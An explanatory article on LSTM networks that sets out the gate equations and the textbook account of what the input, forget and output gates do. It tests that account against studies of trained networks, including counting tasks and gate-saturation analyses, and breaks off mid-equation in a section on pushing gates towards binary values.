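# What LSTM gates are said to do and what they do in trained networks

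## The LSTM cell and the standard account of its gates

A long short-term memory network, or LSTM, is a neural network for sequences such as text, speech or sensor readings. It processes a sequence one element at a time and keeps a set of numbers, updated at each step, that carry information from earlier elements to later ones. Each number has three gates, learned multipliers that control what enters it, what stays in it and what leaves it. *Long Short-Term Memory* (Hochreiter and Schmidhuber, 1997) introduced the design with two of the gates, and *Learning to Forget* (Gers, Schmidhuber and Cummins, 2000) added the third. In the mid-2010s LSTMs were the usual choice for speech recognition, translation and language modelling. Transformers have since replaced them in most of that work, but the current draft of Jurafsky and Martin's textbook on language processing still has a chapter on LSTMs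 (*RNNs and LSTMs*, 2026).

In the usual explanation of the LSTM, the forget gate erases information from the cell state, the input gate admits new information, and the output gate reveals the state to the rest of the network. The design alone doesn't show whether the gates of a trained network do this, because their behaviour depends on training. Researchers tested the explanation by examining trained LSTMs, mostly between 2015 and 2021.

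### Recurrent networks and the vanishing gradient

An ordinary feedforward network maps one input to one output and keeps nothing between inputs. A recurrent network has a loop. At step t it combines the current input xₜ, a list of numbers that stands for a word, say, with its own hidden state from the step before, hₜ₋₁:

```
hₜ = tanh(W xₜ + U hₜ₋₁ + b)
```

W and U are tables of weights, b is a list of offsets called biases, and tanh squashes any number into the range from −1 to 1. The network uses the same weights at every step. Another layer turns hₜ into a prediction, such as a probability for each possible next word.

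Training lowers the prediction error by making small changes to the weights. For each weight, an algorithm computes a gradient, which is the rate at which the error changes as the weight changes. When the error at step 21 depends on a word at step 1, the algorithm works back through every step between them, and each step multiplies the signal by the slope of the squashing function times a recurrent weight. Hochreiter and Schmidhuber note that the slope of the logistic sigmoid, which squashes numbers into the range from 0 to 1, never exceeds 0.25, so along any one path a weight smaller than 4 makes the signal shrink. A weight of 2 leaves at most half of the signal after each step and about a millionth after 20 steps. Because of this shrinkage, called the vanishing gradient, training barely adjusts the weights to carry the early word forward, even though the network is able to do so.

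Starting with larger weights does not generally help. With a sigmoid, the slope falls towards zero faster than the weight grows, and when their product exceeds 1, the signal explodes instead of vanishing.

### The equations

An LSTM layer consists of units, often several hundred, and each has its own running value, the cell state c. At every step the layer computes:

```
iₜ = σ(Wᵢ xₜ + Uᵢ hₜ₋₁ + bᵢ)        input gate
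fₜ = σ(W_f xₜ + U_f hₜ₋₁ + b_f)     forget gate
oₜ = σ(Wₒ xₜ + Uₒ hₜ₋₁ + bₒ)        output gate
gₜ = tanh(W_g xₜ + U_g hₜ₋₁ + b_g)  candidate
cₜ = fₜ ⊙ cₜ₋₁ + iₜ ⊙ gₜ            cell state
hₜ = oₜ ⊙ tanh(cₜ)                  hidden state
```

The symbol σ is the logistic sigmoid, so a gate's value lies strictly between 0 and 1. A weighted sum of 0 gives a gate value of 0.5, a sum of 3 gives 0.95, and a sum of −3 gives 0.05. The candidate g is the new content the unit could add at this step, and it can be positive or negative. All four quantities take the same two inputs, the current word and the previous hidden state, and differ only in their weights and squashing function.

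The sign ⊙ means multiplication unit by unit. The fifth equation is the heart of the design: multiply the old cell state by f, multiply the candidate by i, add the two. With f at 1 and i at 0 the cell state passes through unchanged; with f at 0 and i at 1 the candidate replaces it. Written out over many steps, c is a weighted sum of all past candidates, and since it is a sum it can grow well beyond 1. The last equation squashes it again and multiplies by o. Only h leaves the unit. The next layer receives h, and so do the gates at the following step, while c stays inside. (Some versions add "peephole" connections, through which the gates also receive c.)

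### One unit over five words

A network that reads *The lamps near her glow* and predicts each next word has to favour *glow* over *glows* after *her*. The plural subject, *lamps*, comes two words before the singular pronoun *her*. A single unit can keep track of the subject with a cell state that is positive for plural and negative for singular. In this example, the cell state starts at c = 0, and the gate and candidate values are hypothetical.

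| Word read | f | i | g | c | o | h |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.00 |
| lamps | 0.10 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.86 | 0.05 | 0.03 |
| near | 0.98 | 0.03 | −0.40 | 0.83 | 0.05 | 0.03 |
| her | 0.98 | 0.03 | −0.90 | 0.78 | 0.95 | 0.62 |
| glow | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.04 | 0.05 | 0.00 |

At *lamps*, the unit adds 0.95 × 0.90, or 0.855, to a cell state of almost zero. At *near*, the forget gate keeps 98% of that, and the input gate reduces the candidate from −0.40 to −0.012. At the pronoun, which is singular, the candidate drops to −0.90, but the input gate is at 0.03, so only −0.027 reaches the cell state. If the input gate had been at 0.95 here, the cell state would have fallen to about −0.04 and lost the plural, even with the forget gate still at 0.98.

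The output gate stays at 0.05 until *her*, the last word before the verb, where it rises to 0.95. This increases the hidden state from 0.03 to 0.62, and the next layer can use this larger value to raise the score of *glow*. After the network reads the verb, the forget gate drops to 0.05 and clears the cell.

A forget gate must stay closer to 1 to hold a value over a long gap than over two words, because the losses multiply. If the gate stays at a constant value f and nothing is added to the cell state, the state is multiplied by fⁿ over n steps. The timescale in the table below is the number of steps after which about 37% of the state remains.

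| Forget gate, held constant | Left after 20 steps | Timescale in steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.82 | 99.5 |
| 0.95 | 0.36 | 19.5 |
| 0.9 | 0.12 | 9.5 |
| 0.5 | 0.000001 | 1.4 |

A gate at 0.9 is nearly open but loses almost nine-tenths of the content over 20 steps, so calling a gate "close to 1" means little without the threshold and the length of the gap. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of the Forget Gate* (van der Westhuizen and Lasenby, 2018) works out two further cases. A common initial bias puts the forget gate near 0.73, which leaves about 4% of the content after ten steps. A gate at 0.9987 keeps 97% over 20 steps, but the weighted sum inside the sigmoid has to reach about 6.7 to produce that value.

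During training, each step back along the cell state multiplies the gradient by that step's f, as van der Westhuizen and Lasenby derive. The middle column of the table therefore also gives the share of the error signal that travels back 20 steps by this route. The signal also travels back through h and the gates, where it is multiplied by the same kind of shrinking factors as in an ordinary recurrent network.

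### What the designers wanted the gates for

The 1997 design began with the error signal. Hochreiter and Schmidhuber asked what a unit with a connection to itself would need if the signal were to pass back through it unchanged. The slope times the self-connection has to equal 1, and the solution is a linear unit with a self-connection of exactly 1.0, which they named the constant error carrousel. In the notation above, the forget gate did not exist and its place held a fixed 1:

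```
cₜ = cₜ₋₁ + iₜ ⊙ gₜ
```

Such a unit learns badly on its own, and they gave two reasons. First, if the unit should switch on at one input and stay on, a single incoming weight has to let that input in and also keep later, irrelevant inputs from switching the unit off, so training pushes the weight up at some steps and down at others. Second, the outgoing weight has a similar conflict, because it has to deliver the stored content at one moment and leave the receiving unit undisturbed at the next. Gates relieve both conflicts by making the effect of a fixed weight depend on the context. In the paper's terms, the input gate protects the stored content from irrelevant inputs, and the output gate protects other units from stored content that is currently irrelevant.

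Hochreiter and Schmidhuber's evidence for the output gate came from a prediction task, the embedded Reber grammar. The network reads strings generated by a small random grammar and predicts each next symbol. Most symbols are easy to predict, but the second-to-last depends on the second. Early attempts to store the second symbol can spoil predictions that the network already makes well. They report that they did not achieve fast learning without output gates, but they did not report whether a trained network keeps its output gates shut until the stored symbol matters.

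They also thought that a network does not always need both gates. In another task, the last symbol of a sequence matched the first, 100 steps earlier. A network with a memory cell and an input gate but no output gate succeeded in all 18 trials, after an average of 5,040 training sequences, while ordinary recurrent networks failed every time. A companion paper, *LSTM Can Solve Hard Long Time Lag Problems*, describes a harder task, adding two marked numbers from a sequence of a thousand or more. After training, the network got an average of one in 2,560 test sequences wrong. These networks had no forget gate, so the fixed self-connection carried the values across the gap, and the gates controlled access to it.

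The forget gate was added so that a network could reset its own cells. In the 1997 experiments, the network's activations were reset to zero after every sequence, but a continual stream has no marked ends at which to do this. A cell that only adds can drift far from zero, where tanh(c) is nearly flat, so the output hardly responds and the gradient vanishes again. Gers and colleagues found that the original LSTM failed on continual versions of standard benchmark tasks and that LSTM with forget gates solved them easily. Their gate replaces the fixed 1 with a learned factor, but any factor below 1 brings back the decay that the carrousel had removed.

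### The tutorial version

Many readers know the gates from Christopher Olah's online tutorial *Understanding LSTM Networks* (2015). Olah compares the cell state to a conveyor belt and walks through one step of a language model. The cell state might hold the gender of the current subject, so that the model can choose the right pronoun. When a new subject appears, the model should use the forget gate to "forget the gender of the old subject" and then the input gate to add the gender of the new one. After reading a subject, the model might output whether it is singular or plural, in case a verb comes next. Olah writes that a gate value of 0 means "let nothing through" and a value of 1 means "let everything through".

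Olah's example only describes what one would want a language model to do, and he reports no measurements of a model doing it.

Textbooks describe the gates in much the same way. In the chapter *Long Short-Term Memory (LSTM)* of the online textbook *Dive into Deep Learning*, the output gate serves "to read out the entries from the cell", the input gate "to decide when to read data into the cell", and the forget gate to reset the cell's content. If the forget gate is always near 1 and the input gate always near 0, the cell keeps its past content, and the chapter presents this as a design to alleviate vanishing gradients. The chapter's example code trains an LSTM of 256 units on the text of *The Time Machine* and prints the error and some generated text, but no gate values. In lecture slides from Rose-Hulman (2024), the output gate decides "what data is required for the current hidden state".

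In 1997, Hochreiter and Schmidhuber justified the gates largely by the problem of conflicting weight updates during training. The tutorials instead describe which facts a trained network stores, discards and outputs at particular words. The first account does not imply the second. A gate could relieve conflicts early in training and end up nearly constant, in which case the original argument would hold but the tutorials would be wrong about that gate.

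### Six claims

Put in a form that an experiment could contradict, the standard account comes to this:

1. **Gates work as switches.** Their values should lie near 0 or 1 most of the time. A gate that hovers around 0.5 is a volume control.
2. **The forget gate erases content when it goes out of date.** Its value should fall at identifiable moments, such as the arrival of a new subject, and stay high between them.
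3. **The input gate admits what matters and blocks the rest.** It should be higher at words that bear on later predictions than at words that do not.
4. **The output gate withholds content until it is needed.** While a unit holds a fact the gate should be low, and it should rise at the point of use.
5. **Gates only regulate, while the candidate supplies the content.** The gates' own values should then add little information about the sequence, and a network with a weakened candidate should suffer badly.
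6. **Gates make long-range memory learnable.** Without them, training should fail across gaps that the full LSTM can bridge.

One of these claims can be false while another is true. A forget gate might fall at exactly the right moments but only from 0.8 to 0.4, which would support the second claim and count against the first. The sixth claim is about training and doesn't describe what any gate does afterwards. It also doesn't establish which part of the LSTM is responsible for learning across long gaps, since the 1997 design did so with a fixed self-connection.

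The lamp example fits the first five claims because its numbers were chosen to fit them, but other numbers would have worked equally well for the network. The LSTM adds the product of i and g to the cell state. At *near*, an input gate of 0.03 and a candidate of −0.40 gave a product of −0.012. An input gate of 0.95 and a candidate of about −0.013 would give the same result, but the product would then be small because the candidate is close to zero, even though the input gate is open.

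The output gate could stay at 0.95 from *lamps* onwards. The hidden state would then be 0.66, 0.64 and 0.62 over the three words before the verb, and the plural would be available to the next layer throughout. This need not do any harm, because a weight that favours plural verbs over singular ones hardly matters after *near*, where other units have already lowered the scores of all verbs. The forget gate doesn't have to erase the cell state at the right moment either. If it stayed at 0.9 from *near* onwards, the cell state would still be about 0.66 at *her*, and most of that would fade over the next 20 words without a signal to forget.

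Training compares such solutions only by their prediction error, so when the errors are equal, it does not favor the one that matches the names of the gates. A real layer allows even more solutions, because it can spread a fact such as the subject's number over dozens of units, none of which behaves like the unit in the table.

Hochreiter and Schmidhuber had already described a version of this, which they called the abuse problem. Early in training, a network can often lower its error without storing anything over time, so it tends to use its memory cells as bias cells, whose constant output only shifts the thresholds of other units. Two cells may also end up storing the same thing. In either case, the cells can take a long time to become available for memory. Hochreiter and Schmidhuber's remedies were to add cells one at a time, whenever the error stopped falling, or to give the output gates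 a negative initial bias so that the cells' output started close to zero.

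## Small networks trained to count, hold a letter and copy a string

On a small artificial task, a researcher can work out in advance what each gate should do and then check this against a trained network. In *Exploring LSTMs*, Edwin Chen (2017) trained small LSTMs on four such tasks, in which they predicted the next character of made-up strings. He coloured each character by the value of one unit's gate, cell state or hidden state. For most of the tasks, he wrote down beforehand what he expected to see.

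This evidence is informal because Chen shows only one network per task, picks the units by eye and gives colours instead of numerical gate values. His pictures show what an LSTM can learn to do, but not how often LSTMs learn it.

### Counting letters

The simplest strings had up to ten a's, an X, and then the same number of b's. To predict where the b's stop, a network has to keep a count. Chen's network, a single layer of ten units, learned the training lengths perfectly and counted correctly up to 18, but after 19 a's it produced only 18 b's. LSTMs trained on real text can also contain units that count, such as one that tracks the length of a line.

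Chen expected one unit to count the a's, and unit 2 did. Its cell state and hidden state tracked the number of a's and then the number of b's. Its input gate and candidate stayed roughly constant over each half of the string, as they should if the unit adds a fixed amount per letter. Chen warns that this is far from the only way an LSTM can learn to count.

This task hardly tests the standard account, because every a and every b matters and the input gate has nothing to block. So Chen made the task harder by using strings such as aaXaXaaYbbbbb, where the network had to count the a's, ignore the X's among them, and produce the b's after the Y. He predicted that the network would have a counting unit whose input gate was at zero on every X.

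Unit 20 matched the prediction. Its cell state rose until the Y and then fell, and its input gate closed on the X's. Its candidate was fully active on the X's, so each X would have changed the count if the gate had been open. A network can also keep out an irrelevant symbol with a candidate near zero, as in the lamp example, but in this unit the input gate kept the X's out, as the third claim of the standard account predicts.

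Chen adds that a network without an input gate would presumably have learned to ignore the X's some other way, at least on a task this simple. He didn't force the gate open on an X to test whether the network would then produce the wrong number of b's.

Unit 10 of the same network fits the standard account less well. It became active only at the Y, but its cell state at that point depended on the number of a's. Strings with the same number of a's gave values that were identical or within 0.1% of each other. The unit had not been counting, so the count must have reached it from other units, through the previous hidden state. That hidden state feeds the candidate and all three gates, and Chen doesn't establish which of these carried the count into the cell.

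### Holding a letter

In the third task, a string began with A or B, continued with one to ten x's and a Y, and ended with the lowercase form of its first letter. Chen expected one unit to be active after an A and another after a B, and he found both, units 8 and 17. In the A unit, the input gate did not respond to the x's, which again fits the third claim.

The fourth claim fits this network poorly. The network needs the letter only when it reads the Y, so under that claim the output gate should withhold the letter until then. But the hidden state showed the letter throughout the x's. The hidden state is the output gate times a number between −1 and 1, so its size cannot exceed the gate's value, and a strongly active hidden state means that the gate is well open.

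Chen calls this "inefficient" and suggests that the units may also be counting the x's. A simpler explanation may be that the output gate can open early without harm, as in the lamp example, because other units can keep the scores of a and b low until the Y.

### Copying three letters

For the last task, Chen trained a two-layer LSTM on strings such as abcXabc, in which three letters chosen from a, b and c repeat in the same order after an X. He wasn't sure what a copying unit would look like, so he looked at the hidden states at the X, when the network must have stored all three letters.

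Unit 5 separated the strings that began with c from the rest, and unit 20 seemed to pick out those that began with b. Unit 20's cell state almost seemed to encode the whole three-letter string, but its hidden state stayed off while the network read the letters, as the fourth claim predicts. Chen remarks that at this stage the unit only has to keep its memory.

When Chen followed the units across the whole string, however, he found that unit 20 was active whenever the *next* letter was b, and unit 5 whenever the next letter was c. At the X, the next letter is always the first letter of the string, so a unit that predicts b looks exactly like a unit that stores an initial b, and the two can be told apart only at later positions. As far as he could tell, all the units predicted the next letter and none stored the letter at a particular position.

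The network must still store the letters, but perhaps not in a form visible in single units. *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations* (2024) examines a similar task in gated recurrent units, or GRUs, a simpler relative of the LSTM with two gates and no separate cell state. Networks of 128 units or more learned to store the letter at each position in its own subspace, a set of weighted combinations of units. Networks of 48 or 64 units instead used the magnitude of the stored pattern to represent the letter at each position. Chen's method of viewing one unit at a time could easily miss either arrangement, though nobody has shown that his LSTM used one of them.

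### What an exact counter needs

Chen's counter lost a single b at 19, and the LSTM equations show how small a flaw is enough for that. Suppose that a unit should add a fixed step s to its cell state at every a and subtract s at every b, so that it returns to zero when the numbers match. At an a, the update has to satisfy

```
f c + i g = c + s,   which gives   i g = s + (1 − f) c
```

where c is the old cell state. This must hold at every count. If f is 1, the last term vanishes and the product i × g is simply s. If f stays at some value below 1, the unit loses a share of its content at each step, and i × g has to grow with the count to make up for the loss. But i × g cannot exceed 1, so at a high enough count the unit falls behind. An exact counter with no upper limit therefore needs f = 1, with i × g equal to s at every a and −s at every b.

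In the equation, i and g matter only through their product, so an input gate at 0.5 with a candidate of 0.8 counts as well as an input gate at 1 with a candidate of 0.4. The product is hard to keep constant because the input gate and the candidate both depend on the previous hidden state, which changes as the count rises. Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2018), in *On the Practical Computational Power of Finite Precision RNNs for Language Recognition*, therefore propose pushing the gates and the candidate to their limits, with f = 1, i = 1 and g = ±1 on a counting step. The squashing functions are almost flat near their limits, so a change in the hidden state barely affects the step. The unit skips a symbol by setting i to 0 and keeping f at 1, and resets the count by setting both gates to 0.

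A counting step therefore needs the forget gate and the input gate fully open at the same time. Weiss and colleagues use this to explain why a GRU cannot count without limit. A GRU replaces its old value with a weighted average of that value and a candidate, so the more of the candidate it adds, the less of the old value it keeps. Its values also stay between −1 and 1. An LSTM whose input and forget gates are tied in the same way, with i = 1 − f, cannot keep an unlimited count in one unit either.

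Now suppose that the forget gate is at 0.99 and that each a adds 1. After n a's the cell state is

```
c = 1 + f + f² + … + fⁿ⁻¹ = (1 − fⁿ) / (1 − f)
```

This comes to 9.6 after 10 letters and 63 after 100, and it never exceeds 100. The b's make the problem worse, because the cell state keeps leaking while the unit subtracts 1 for each b.

| Number of a's | Cell state after the a's | b's until it is back at zero | Cell state after equally many b's |
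|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.6 | 9.1 | −0.9 |
| 100 | 63.4 | 48.9 | −40.2 |
| 1,000 | 100.0 | 69.0 | −100.0 |

This unit's count reaches zero within 69 b's, however many a's it has read. The same forget gate would be good enough to hold a letter over ten x's.

When the forget gate's value f is slightly below 1, the count after n a's and n b's is off by about n²(1 − f). To end within half a count of zero, f has to exceed about 0.995 for n = 10 and about 0.99995 for n = 100, so the weighted sum inside the sigmoid has to reach about 5.3 and 9.9 respectively. The sigmoid never reaches 1 exactly, but 32-bit floating-point arithmetic rounds it to 1 once the sum passes about 17, so a computer can run a perfect counter if the weights are large enough.

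### A counter built by hand

Lan, Chemla and Katzir (2024), in *Bridging the Empirical-Theoretical Gap in Neural Network Formal Language Learning*, built such a counter by setting the weights by hand. Their LSTM has three units and reads strings of n a's followed by n b's, written aⁿbⁿ, with a marker at the start and end. It gives the correct probabilities for the next symbol at every step, for any n.

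The biases of the forget and input gates are set to 127, so both gates stay at 1 throughout the string and counting depends entirely on the candidate. In the third unit, the candidate is +1 at an a and −1 at a b, so the cell state always equals the number of a's minus the number of b's so far. The other two units store a constant 1 at the start marker.

Only the output gates change. When the network reads an a, the counting unit's output gate is closed and the network shows one of the constants instead. When it reads a b, the gate opens and shows the squashed count, which is positive while more b's are due and zero when the numbers match. This output gate works exactly as described in the fourth claim, but Lan, Chemla and Katzir designed it that way. The network solves its task perfectly even though its forget gate never erases anything and its input gate never blocks anything.

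### How far trained counters get

Weiss and colleagues thought the saturated solution would be relatively easy to reach and maintain in practice. They trained LSTMs and GRUs with ten units to accept strings of the form aⁿbⁿ, with n up to 100, and reject others. The LSTM classified strings correctly up to n = 256. On a three-part version, aⁿbⁿcⁿ, an LSTM trained with n up to 50 was correct up to n = 100. Some of the LSTM's units clearly counted. In the three-part task two units did so, which matches the two counters in the textbook solution.

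The GRU wrongly accepted strings with one b too many starting at n = 39, well inside its training range. Weiss and colleagues also tested both networks on 1,000 strings per task whose letter counts differed by at most a few. The LSTM counted more accurately than the GRU, though not exactly, scoring 100% on the two-part strings and 98.6% on the three-part ones, while the GRU scored about 87% on each.

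Balanced brackets pose much the same problem, since a network has to add one for each opening bracket and subtract one for each closing bracket. *LSTM Networks Can Perform Dynamic Counting* (Suzgun and colleagues, 2019) found that an LSTM with a single unit can learn this. *Exploring the Long-Term Generalization of Counting Behavior in RNNs* (El-Naggar, Madhyastha and Weyde, 2022) used the same set-up to test longer strings, training ten single-unit LSTMs on 10,000 strings of 2 to 50 brackets. On strings of 52 to 100 brackets, every network got at least 99.8% right. On strings of 1,000 brackets, no network got any string completely right, and the first mistake came on average at bracket 917.

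Lan and colleagues made the most thorough search. They trained LSTMs the same size as their hand-built one in 3,360 configurations, varying the amount of data, the starting weights and the methods used to prevent overfitting. The best network, chosen by its error on a separate set of strings, was trained on no n above 21. It was correct up to n = 72 and failed at 73.

| Study | Strings | Longest in training | Result on longer strings |
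|---|---|---|---|
| Chen | aⁿXbⁿ | n = 10 | correct to n = 18 |
| Weiss and colleagues | aⁿbⁿ | n = 100 | correct to n = 256 |
| Weiss and colleagues | aⁿbⁿcⁿ | n = 50 | correct to n = 100 |
| El-Naggar and colleagues | balanced brackets | 50 brackets | at least 99.8% correct at 52–100, none correct at 1,000 |
| Lan and colleagues | aⁿbⁿ | n = 21 | correct to n = 72 |

These networks all count beyond their training lengths, so they have learned more than a list of cases. But in the letter-counting tasks they reach only about two to three and a half times the longest training count.

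The mistakes suggest that the cell state leaks, which would make the count run out too soon. Chen's network stopped one b early, and the best network of Lan and colleagues began to accept strings with one b too few at n = 73. El-Naggar and colleagues gave their LSTMs 500 opening brackets followed by 500 closing ones, and most failed shortly before the end. The LSTMs did better when the nesting depth rose and fell in short runs than when it grew large. This also fits a leak, since a unit with f below 1 loses an amount proportional to its current count.

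Weiss and colleagues' network failed the other way, accepting one b too many. They attribute this to gates that are not fully saturated, giving the example of a unit that goes up by 0.99 at each a but down by only 0.98 at each b. Even with a perfect forget gate, such a unit has 0.98 left after 98 a's and 98 b's, enough for one more b.

An LSTM can also score well on a test set while counting poorly. Dave, Giles and colleagues (2024), in *Precision, Stability, and Generalization*, trained LSTMs from ten random starts on strings of up to 40 symbols and tested them on strings of 41 to 500. For aⁿbⁿcⁿ, average accuracy was 99.3% when the incorrect test strings were random. It fell to 74.4% when they were nearly correct, with one letter too many in one part and one too few in another.

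For comparison, Dave and colleagues froze LSTMs at their random starting weights and trained only the final classifier. These networks averaged 93.1% on the random strings and 74.5% on the close ones, where fully trained LSTMs did no better on average. The best trained LSTM reached 87.5% on the close strings, against 75.6% for the best frozen one. The ten-unit LSTM of Weiss and colleagues had done much better on close strings, but they report one network, while Dave and colleagues average over ten smaller ones whose results varied widely.

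Newer designs have not removed the problem. *On Subquadratic Architectures* (2026) tests xLSTM, a recent extension of the LSTM, after training at length 128. One version scored 100% on aⁿbⁿ at that length, 94.3% at length 512 and 83.4% at 2,048. It scored 100% at all three lengths on parity, which only requires tracking whether a number is odd or even. Parity needs a memory with two values, and small errors need not add up if each step brings the memory back to one of them, but a count has no such fixed values to return to.

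### Why training stops short of the exact solution

Training adjusts a weight in proportion to the slope of the error, and near saturation the slope of the sigmoid is almost zero. At f = 0.995 it is about 0.005, and at f = 0.99995 about 0.00005. So as the counter improves, the signal that would further improve its forget gate gets weaker. Consistent with this, El-Naggar and colleagues report that LSTMs with a lower error kept count for longer, but the error fell more and more slowly during training. In a trial, training for 100 rounds instead of 30 brought no additional benefit. Only a few networks showed any saturation in what they call a cursory inspection.

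Flat slopes cannot fully explain why trained networks miss the exact solution, because networks without gates miss it too. *Theoretical Conditions and Empirical Failure of Bracket Counting on Long Sequences* (2023) studies a recurrent network with a single linear cell, which has no squashing function and so cannot saturate. It proves that such a cell must meet two conditions to count exactly, and finds that trained cells generally do not meet them.

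Another reason is that short strings do not require an exact counter. Suppose a unit with a forget gate at 0.99 adds 1 at each a, subtracts 0.904 at each b, and ends the string when the cell state drops below 0.5. Subtracting less than 1 makes up for the 1% of the cell state lost at each step. This unit is right for every n from 1 to 13 and stops one b early at 14. It makes no mistakes on training strings with n up to 10, so those strings put little pressure on the network to learn an exact counter.

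In Lan and colleagues' experiment, long strings were also rare. Their random grammar added another pair of letters with probability 0.7, so about four strings in 10,000 have an n of 22 or more. About five in a trillion have an n of 73 or more, where their best network fails. Getting such strings right could hardly lower a network's training error.

Lan and colleagues compared the training error of the hand-built network, which counts exactly, with that of the trained ones. The best trained network had almost exactly the same error, 0.358. Another, trained without early stopping or penalties on its weights, had a slightly lower error, 0.357, although it gave the right symbol at only 65% of the predictable steps on the test strings. Because it had fitted accidental features of the training set, it scored better than the exact counter on the measure that training uses.

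L1 and L2 regularization, the usual remedies against overfitting, make matters worse for the exact counter because they penalize large weights, and the hand-built counter needs weights of 127 to saturate its gates. With the mildest L2 penalty tested, the lowest total of loss and penalty was about 37,200 near the hand-built network and about 42 near the best trained one. Training with this penalty therefore favours small weights, which leave the gates unsaturated.

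Lan and colleagues propose a different penalty, based on minimum description length. It is the number of bits needed to write down the weights plus the number needed to encode the training data using the network's predictions. A large whole number such as 127 takes fewer bits to write down than a trained weight with many decimals. The hand-built network scores about 3,900 and the trained one about 5,900, where lower is better. The hand-built network also had the lowest score in the region they examined around it.

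They explored only part of the space of possible weights, and they say that networks with better scores and worse performance could lie elsewhere. They also did not train an LSTM in this way. The number of bits changes in jumps as a weight changes, so it has no slope for the usual training algorithm to follow. In *Minimum Description Length Recurrent Neural Networks*, Lan, Geyer and colleagues (2021) had used the same principle in an evolutionary search and found small networks that they proved count exactly for inputs of any length. These networks were not LSTMs.

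Abudy, Well and colleagues (2025), in *A Minimum Description Length Approach to Regularization in Neural Networks*, then tested whether training would preserve a perfect solution. They started from recurrent networks, again not LSTMs, that already solved aⁿbⁿ, aⁿbⁿcⁿ or balanced brackets exactly. Ordinary training with L1, L2 or no penalty moved the weights away from the exact solution and made the test results worse. In a related experiment with an evolutionary search that could change only the weights, the error ended only about 0.1 to 0.2% above the best possible for aⁿbⁿ and just over 1% above it for brackets. With the description-length penalty, the search stayed within 0.1% of the best possible error on all three tasks.

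## How often gates are fully open or closed

An exact counter needs gate values of 0 and 1, and training on artificial strings usually doesn't quite produce them. Under the first, broader claim of the standard account, gate values in any trained LSTM should lie near 0 or 1 most of the time. The results of two studies of networks trained on real text seem to conflict. Karpathy, Johnson and Fei-Fei (2015), in *Visualizing and Understanding Recurrent Networks*, found layers in which gates were frequently open or closed. Li, He and colleagues (2018), in *Towards Binary-Valued Gates for Robust LSTM Training*, found that most gate values in a translation model lay in the middle of the range.

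### Saturation plots

Karpathy and colleagues trained networks to predict the next character in two texts, *War and Peace* (3.3 million characters) and the source code of the Linux kernel (6.2 million). The LSTMs had one to three layers. Single-layer networks had 64 to 512 units, and deeper ones had smaller layers, which kept the number of weights about the same. They then ran the trained networks on test text and recorded the gate values at each character. They called a gate left-saturated when its value was below 0.1, right-saturated when it was above 0.9, and unsaturated in between.

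They then drew a saturation plot for each kind of gate, with one circle per gate. A circle's horizontal position is the share of characters at which the gate was above 0.9, and its vertical position is the share at which it was below 0.1. A gate that is almost always open therefore sits at the bottom right, and one that is almost always closed sits at the top left. A gate that is open at 60% of characters and closed at 35% sits close to the diagonal between those corners, where the shares add up to 1. A gate that stays between 0.1 and 0.9 sits at the origin. If gates work as switches, the circles should lie along the diagonal.

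Karpathy and colleagues found gates with a "nearly binary regime of operation" in the second and third layers of their LSTM. Several forget gates were above 0.9 almost all the time, and the researchers describe these units as nearly perfect integrators, which add up their inputs and lose almost nothing. No forget gate was closed all the time. A unit whose forget gate stayed closed would rebuild its cell state from scratch at every character, like a unit in a feedforward network.

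No output gate was consistently open or consistently closed either, so no unit was always shown to the rest of the network or always hidden from it. An output gate fixed at 0.5 would also fit that description, but one near the diagonal and away from both corners has to alternate between open and closed, as the fourth claim requires. The plots do not show when the gate opens, so we cannot tell from them whether it opens at the point of use.

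The gates in the first layer, by contrast, lay near the origin, so they were mostly unsaturated. Karpathy and colleagues call this surprising and write that they "struggle to explain" it, but it appeared in all their models. In the first layer of a GRU, the reset gates were almost never above 0.9 and the update gates rarely below 0.1. A GRU unit keeps its old value when its update gate is near 0, so this layer seemed to work much like a feedforward network and make little use of its previous state.

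### Units for quotes and line lengths

The description "nearly perfect integrator" is generous, because the range from 0.9 to 1 covers every timescale from 9.5 steps upwards. A forget gate that stayed at 0.97 would sit in the bottom right corner of the plot, but if nothing were added to the cell state, only 12% of it would be left after 70 characters, about the length of a line in the *War and Peace* file.

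Such a leak can be useful. Karpathy and colleagues found a unit that tracks the length of a line. Its cell state starts high and falls slowly with each character until the next newline. A forget gate at 0.97 would produce this pattern, as would a forget gate at 1 with a small negative addition at every character. Either mechanism is possible, because they coloured the text by the squashed cell state, tanh(c), and did not report this unit's gate values.

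Another unit was active inside quotation marks. In one example it stayed active for about 230 characters, although training propagated errors back through at most 100. Karpathy and colleagues suggest that such units first learn from shorter passages and then generalize to longer ones. Other units were active inside code comments or became more active as indentation deepened.

To keep half its value over 230 characters without adding anything new, the quote unit would need a forget gate averaging about 0.997. It could also maintain its value with a forget gate of 0.9 if it added new content at each character. A cell state of 0.8 would then lose 0.08 per character, and an input gate and candidate with a product of 0.08 would replace the loss. The candidate depends on the previous hidden state, which can carry the information that the quotation is still open. A long-lasting cell state is therefore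 good evidence of memory but weak evidence that the forget gate is saturated.

The networks' predictions also suggest that their memory fades. Karpathy and colleagues compared the LSTM with a model that used only the last 20 characters at predicting the closing brace of a block of code. The LSTM's advantage was slight when the opening brace was up to 20 characters back, grew for distances of up to 60 characters, and then slowly shrank.

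### Middle values in a translation model

Li and colleagues trained a German-to-English translation model on about 153,000 sentence pairs. One LSTM, the encoder, read the German sentence, and a second, the decoder, produced the English one. Each had two layers of 256 units. After training, the researchers ran 10,000 of the training pairs through the model and drew histograms of the forget and input gate values in the decoder's first layer.

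Li and colleagues describe the histograms in two ways. In their introduction, they say most values are "in the middle state (around 0.5)", but later they call the distributions "relatively uniform", with no clear concentration. These are different shapes, since a uniform distribution has only 20% of its values between 0.4 and 0.6. But it has 80% between 0.1 and 0.9, so on either description most values are unsaturated by Karpathy and colleagues' thresholds. Li and colleagues call such values ambiguous and think they contradict the purpose of the gates.

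A histogram pools the gate values of all units at all steps. If 26 of the 256 forget gates stayed at 0.99 throughout, they would supply a tenth of the values, but the histogram would not show that these came from the same few units. A saturation plot would show those gates as 26 circles in one corner, but it would place a gate that is always at 0.15 and a gate that is always at 0.85 at the same point, the origin.

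### Pushing gates towards 0 and 1

Li and colleagues wanted gates that were clearly open or closed. An obvious way is to make the sigmoid steeper by dividing the weighted sum inside it by a small number. They argue that this only rescales the weights, so it cannot guarantee that the gates end up near 0 or 1. Their own method adds random noise to the input and forget gates during training:

```
gate = σ( (a + log U − log(1 − U)) / τ )
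```

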